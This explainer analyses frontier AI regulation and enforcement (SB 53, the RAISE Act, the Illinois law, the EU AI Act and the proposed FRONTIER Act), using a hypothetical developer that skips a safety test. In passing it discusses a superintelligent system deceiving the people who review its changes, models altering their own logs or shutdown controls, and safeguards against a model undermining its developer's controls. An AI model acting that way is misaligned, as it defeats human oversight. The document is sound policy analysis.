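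Without preparation, a government could run out of time. If automation made AI progress ten times faster, a regulation that took 180 days to write would arrive after almost five years' worth of progress at the old rate. IFP makes 23 recommendations for preparing. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body. Another is a data centre built so that outsiders could verify what its chips were doing. Any treaty like MIRI's would also need this kind of verification.

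IFP also argues that if governments don't prepare, a frightened public may demand crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. According to a count Landes cites in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, voters decided about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 elections and passed about 33 that were restrictive. But voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so better preparation for AI risks might not have changed the results.

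The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a leading AI company to slow or shut down a model that the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to build the technical means to obey. The government could then act quickly without having to define superintelligence in advance, but officials would have wide discretion, and a shutdown order can't disable copies of the weights that other people hold.

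Minimum safeguards for automated research would complement that power. IFP wants Congress to require companies to report incidents, protect whistle-blowers and disclose how they manage the risks of such research. Congress could also adopt Khanna's proposed standards for containment and kill switches without his ban.

The safeguards for Northlake could be fairly simple. The company would log every change that a model made to the code or data used in training, and a named person could reject any of them. Each reviewer would handle a limited number of changes, so that approval didn't become a formality. The company could not let a model alter its own logs, containment or shutdown controls except in an isolated test. The coding model and the alignment researcher could continue under these rules, and the university group would have no new duties.

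Congress should adopt safeguards of this kind before it tries to ban superintelligence. These safeguards regulate actions that an engineer can recognise, so a criminal penalty for deliberately breaking them would be fairer than 20 years in prison for misjudging what a model could "easily" become. They would also produce the records that officials need to decide whether to use a power like Lieu and Moran's.

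Human review and logging would not satisfy MIRI. If a superintelligent system could deceive the person reviewing its changes, the log would look normal until it was too late, and only a halt covering both China and the United States would be enough. The Trump administration currently rejects much weaker measures. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to put both the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda when it takes control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto either.

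## How are the rules enforced?

A developer that ignores its own published safety framework breaks the law in California and may breach the EU's AI Act. From 2028, it will also break the law in Illinois. It will face a penalty only if someone finds out and an official decides to act.

Suppose that Northlake, the hypothetical developer with the 90 per cent line, now has a turnover of €20 billion a year. In its framework, Northlake promises to run a virology test before each release. In March 2028 a competitor launches a better model, and Northlake's managers release a new version without running the test. Nobody is hurt, but Northlake states in its transparency report that it completed every assessment in the framework.

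### How the breach could come to light

According to the findings in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, incident reports let the government monitor advanced capabilities that may threaten the public. But Northlake would probably have no incident to report, because a skipped test that harms nobody falls outside the narrow definition of a "critical safety incident" in California and Illinois.

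The deadlines for reporting an incident also differ. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days after discovering the incident. The Illinois General Assembly allowed 72 hours from when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe one has occurred, so a company there can't wait to finish an internal inquiry. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's deadline will be 72 hours, which Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations.

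The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

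A whistleblower is more likely to expose Northlake. The California and Illinois laws protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. One of Northlake's biology testers could tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about the skipped test if she had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law. In Illinois she could also tell the state's emergency management agency. Northlake could not punish her for this or enforce a contract that forbade it.

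These provisions don't cover a tester who goes straight to a newspaper or a salesperson who overhears managers discussing the test. The salesperson would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. In Illinois, the company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. It must also share reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any who are accused in them.

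If Northlake fired the tester, she could sue in California. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that whistleblowers there have a private right of action and can recover legal fees. The Illinois Act creates no such right, but employees can still sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

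The yearly audit in Illinois might also find the breach, since the auditor must describe any material deviation from the framework. In Europe, the Commission can demand documents from Northlake without waiting for a complaint. The state laws give officials no comparable power to inspect a laboratory, though attorneys general can investigate under their general powers.

### From discovery to sanction

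In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Northlake has arguably committed two violations by skipping the test and then making a false statement about it, so it could owe up to $2 million. California has the same good-faith exception for statements as Illinois, but it wouldn't help managers who knew about the skipped test. The law has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework.

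The section doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many. It also allows only monetary penalties and gives no power to order Northlake to withdraw the model.

In Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Northlake's two violations could cost it $4 million if the court treated the false statement as a later violation. Northlake would argue that both were first violations because no court had penalised it before.

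Illinois also has a smaller penalty that doesn't require a lawsuit. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly statement that identifies their owners, offices and contacts. After a hearing, the state's emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information.

In both states, smaller companies have some duties, but the main penalty sections apply only to large frontier developers. To bring a case against a smaller company, an attorney general would need another legal basis, such as consumer-protection law.

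New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) put the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and called the stakes "modest". The Act exempts accredited New York universities that do academic research on AI models, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

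In the EU, the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Breaking a promise in the voluntary code isn't an offence in itself, so the Commission would have to show that Northlake breached the AI Act. Skipping the test could breach the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. The case could go as follows:

1. The AI Office asks Northlake for its test records.
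2. If the records don't settle the matter, the office evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
3. The Commission asks Northlake to fix the problem, and can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. If the Commission intends to impose a fine, it sends Northlake its preliminary findings and lets the company respond.
5. Northlake can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

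The Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, for giving false information or for refusing access to a model. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, that is 15 per cent of turnover. For Northlake, with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

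| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Deadline for incident reports | Private right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Only for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Attorney general; state agency for missing disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | None under the Act |
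| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | None under the Act |

### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

Penalties can come too late to stop a dangerous model, so the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or in-house use. The Secretary would have to find that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is "present or impending". The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but could overrule that official.

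The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could issue the order before that if the danger was too urgent to wait. The second stage, a final order, would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times by making new findings.

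A developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If Northlake made its request on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, the decision would come on day 40, five days before the provisional order ran out.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low standard. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order.

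No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose the use of its main product for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

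Anyone who violated an order that applied to them could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Ignoring a single restriction for 45 days could cost up to $450 million. A person who violated an order wilfully could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The power would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June order against Anthropic, because Lutnick justified that order by the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. But it would stop an administration from using a vaguer law to avoid the hearing and the written findings.

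The limits on the Secretary's power are mostly sensible. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger had passed. The 45 days without court review are harder to defend. A judge could review the evidence within a week while the order stayed in force, which would protect the public just as well.

### Which state duties would the bill displace?

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress can displace one, and the FRONTIER Act would do so in three areas of catastrophic risk:

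- what developers must disclose about their safety work, models and tests
- audits and other assessments by outsiders
- incident reports to governments

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan confirms that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set rules for their own AI purchases and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

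The wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers existing laws. It forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new. The sponsors clearly intend to cover those duties too, and a court would have to decide between the text and their explanation.

The duty that Northlake broke is another uncertain case, because publishing a framework counts as disclosure but following it does not. Whistleblower protection also falls outside the three areas, since the bill refers to disclosures by a developer, not its employees. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, which matters because the July text contains none.

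Supporters of preemption have a good case for one set of reporting rules, because developers must otherwise report the same incident to different offices by different deadlines, and more states may add their own versions. The federal duties would also be stronger in some respects. Theft of weights or loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and developers would have 72 hours to report it. The maximum penalty for ordinary violations would be $1 million a day. If Northlake's breach lasted 60 days, the maximum would be $60 million under the federal rules, compared with $1 million under California's if a court treated the breach as a single violation.

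State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal law. This partly addresses the worry that a federal administration friendly to the industry would ignore violations. But a state couldn't start a case if the federal attorney general was already suing over the same violations, and a case it had already started would pause.

The strongest objections concern the powers states would lose. The override covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the bill's duties apply only above 10²⁶ FLOP. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If a distilled model far below the threshold became dangerous, federal law would impose no duties on its developer, and states couldn't require safety disclosures, audits or incident reports.

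The override also has no delayed start date, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. Northlake could go that year without having to publish a framework under either system.

A single national system would be worth having if Congress fixed both problems. State duties should continue until the matching federal ones begin, and the Under Secretary should be able to lower the threshold. Trahan's rewrite may still change these provisions.

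### What contracts can enforce

A developer can enforce its contracts much faster than a government can enforce a law. Suppose Northlake sells access to its model to a software company, which uses it to build an assistant for hospitals. The contract forbids the company from disabling the safety filters and requires it to report any serious misuse.

If Northlake suspects a breach, a **suspension** clause lets it cut off access immediately, without a court order, while it investigates. Termination ends the contract for good, usually after a serious breach or one the customer fails to fix. These remedies can be harsh on people who did nothing wrong, because every hospital loses the assistant when Northlake suspends the company that supplies it.

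An audit clause lets one party check the other's records. Northlake might use it to inspect the software company's logs to see whether the filters were on. Customers can also ask to audit a developer, but only a large bank or a government department is likely to have the bargaining power to get that right. Most customers have to rely on the developer's published documents.

An indemnity clause sets out who pays when a third party sues. If the software company agrees to indemnify Northlake, it must cover Northlake's losses from the lawsuits described in the contract. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for example, requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model, though this gives Meta little protection if the user has no money.

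Developers can also require business customers to pass on safety duties. Northlake could make the software company put the same restrictions in its contracts with hospitals, and the hospitals could then impose them on their staff. But Northlake has no contract with a nurse who gets around the filters, so it can only put pressure on the software company. Each extra organization between Northlake and the user also makes it harder for Northlake to learn what happened.

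A patient harmed by the assistant usually can't rely on any of these contracts, because generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Courts in the United States make an exception for someone the parties intended to benefit, but commercial contracts often state that they give no rights to anyone else. The indemnity doesn't help the patient directly, because it only determines which company bears the cost.

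The patient could still sue for negligence or under product liability law. The Illinois Act expressly preserves existing remedies, and new EU product liability rules that cover software apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. But the patient has to show that the company's failure caused the injury, so Northlake's skipped virology test would not help prove a claim about a wrong dose of medicine.

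### The record to December 2026

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026, it claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by its own framework. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this required OpenAI to protect against the model acting deceptively or undermining OpenAI's controls.

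OpenAI disputed this. According to Fortune, the company argued that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

No court or regulator has publicly ruled on this allegation. It does show that outsiders can use the published documents to find a possible breach. It also shows how much a developer gains from unclear wording, because a court must decide what a company promised before it can punish the company for breaking that promise.

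Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, had confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The confirmation doesn't mean the FTC has found that anyone broke the law. According to Axios, the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it might pursue a company that advertised safety checks it hadn't done.

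The European Commission's power to demand information from model providers and fine them took effect on 2 August 2026. An information request is an early step and doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine against a general-purpose model provider.

State attorneys general have investigated AI companies under older laws. In August 2025, for example, the Texas attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI for allegedly marketing chatbots as mental-health tools. But no attorney general appears to have sued a developer under SB 53 in its first eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by then.

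There have been public allegations and investigations, but apparently no fines under the frontier AI laws. The absence of fines is only weak evidence that companies are complying, because investigations can take years and officials may be waiting for a clear case. The most forceful government action of 2026, the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, relied on export law instead.

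### Where enforcement is weakest

The state fines are tiny for the companies they cover. A large frontier developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers reduced the maximum fine from $10 million and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

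Suppose Northlake's new version would bring in €2 billion a year, a tenth of the company's revenue. Delaying it by two weeks to run the test would cost about €77 million. If managers thought they had a one in five chance of being caught and fined the maximum, the expected fine for one violation would be $200,000 in California and €120 million in Europe. Only in Europe would running the test be cheaper than risking the fine.

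The comparison may make the EU's penalties look tougher than they are, because the Commission may never impose the maximum fine. It also leaves out the damage a public lawsuit could do to Northlake's reputation, which might cost the company more than any state fine. But a company shouldn't be able to treat a safety violation as a minor business expense. State legislatures should link the maximum fine to revenue, as the EU does, or count each day of a continuing breach separately, as the FRONTIER Act would.

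SB 1047 would instead have linked some penalties to the cost of training. For a violation that caused serious harm, the maximum would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For the $140 million training run described earlier, those maximums would be $14 million and $42 million.

Officials also depend on what developers tell them. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report anything. Members of the public can also file reports, but they rarely see what happens inside a laboratory. The states keep incident reports confidential, and Illinois will publish only anonymised totals and related information, starting by January 2029. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a company that reports nothing has had no incidents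 or has failed to report them.

The FRONTIER Act's wider definition of an incident would help, as would random checks of developers' test records. An official who could ask to see the virology result for any recent release would have caught Northlake in a day.

Developers abroad are harder to punish. The state laws cover them if their models are accessible in the state, but a company with no American assets could ignore a judgment against it, and foreign courts usually refuse to collect another government's penalties. The EU has more leverage because it requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative there, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale in a large market. Neither measure is very effective against a developer that posts its weights online and sells nothing.

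Copies create a similar problem even when the developer is American. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover fine-tuned versions of a restricted model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep running a fine-tuned copy without violating the order, and a foreign competitor that had distilled the model on its own could keep running the distilled version.
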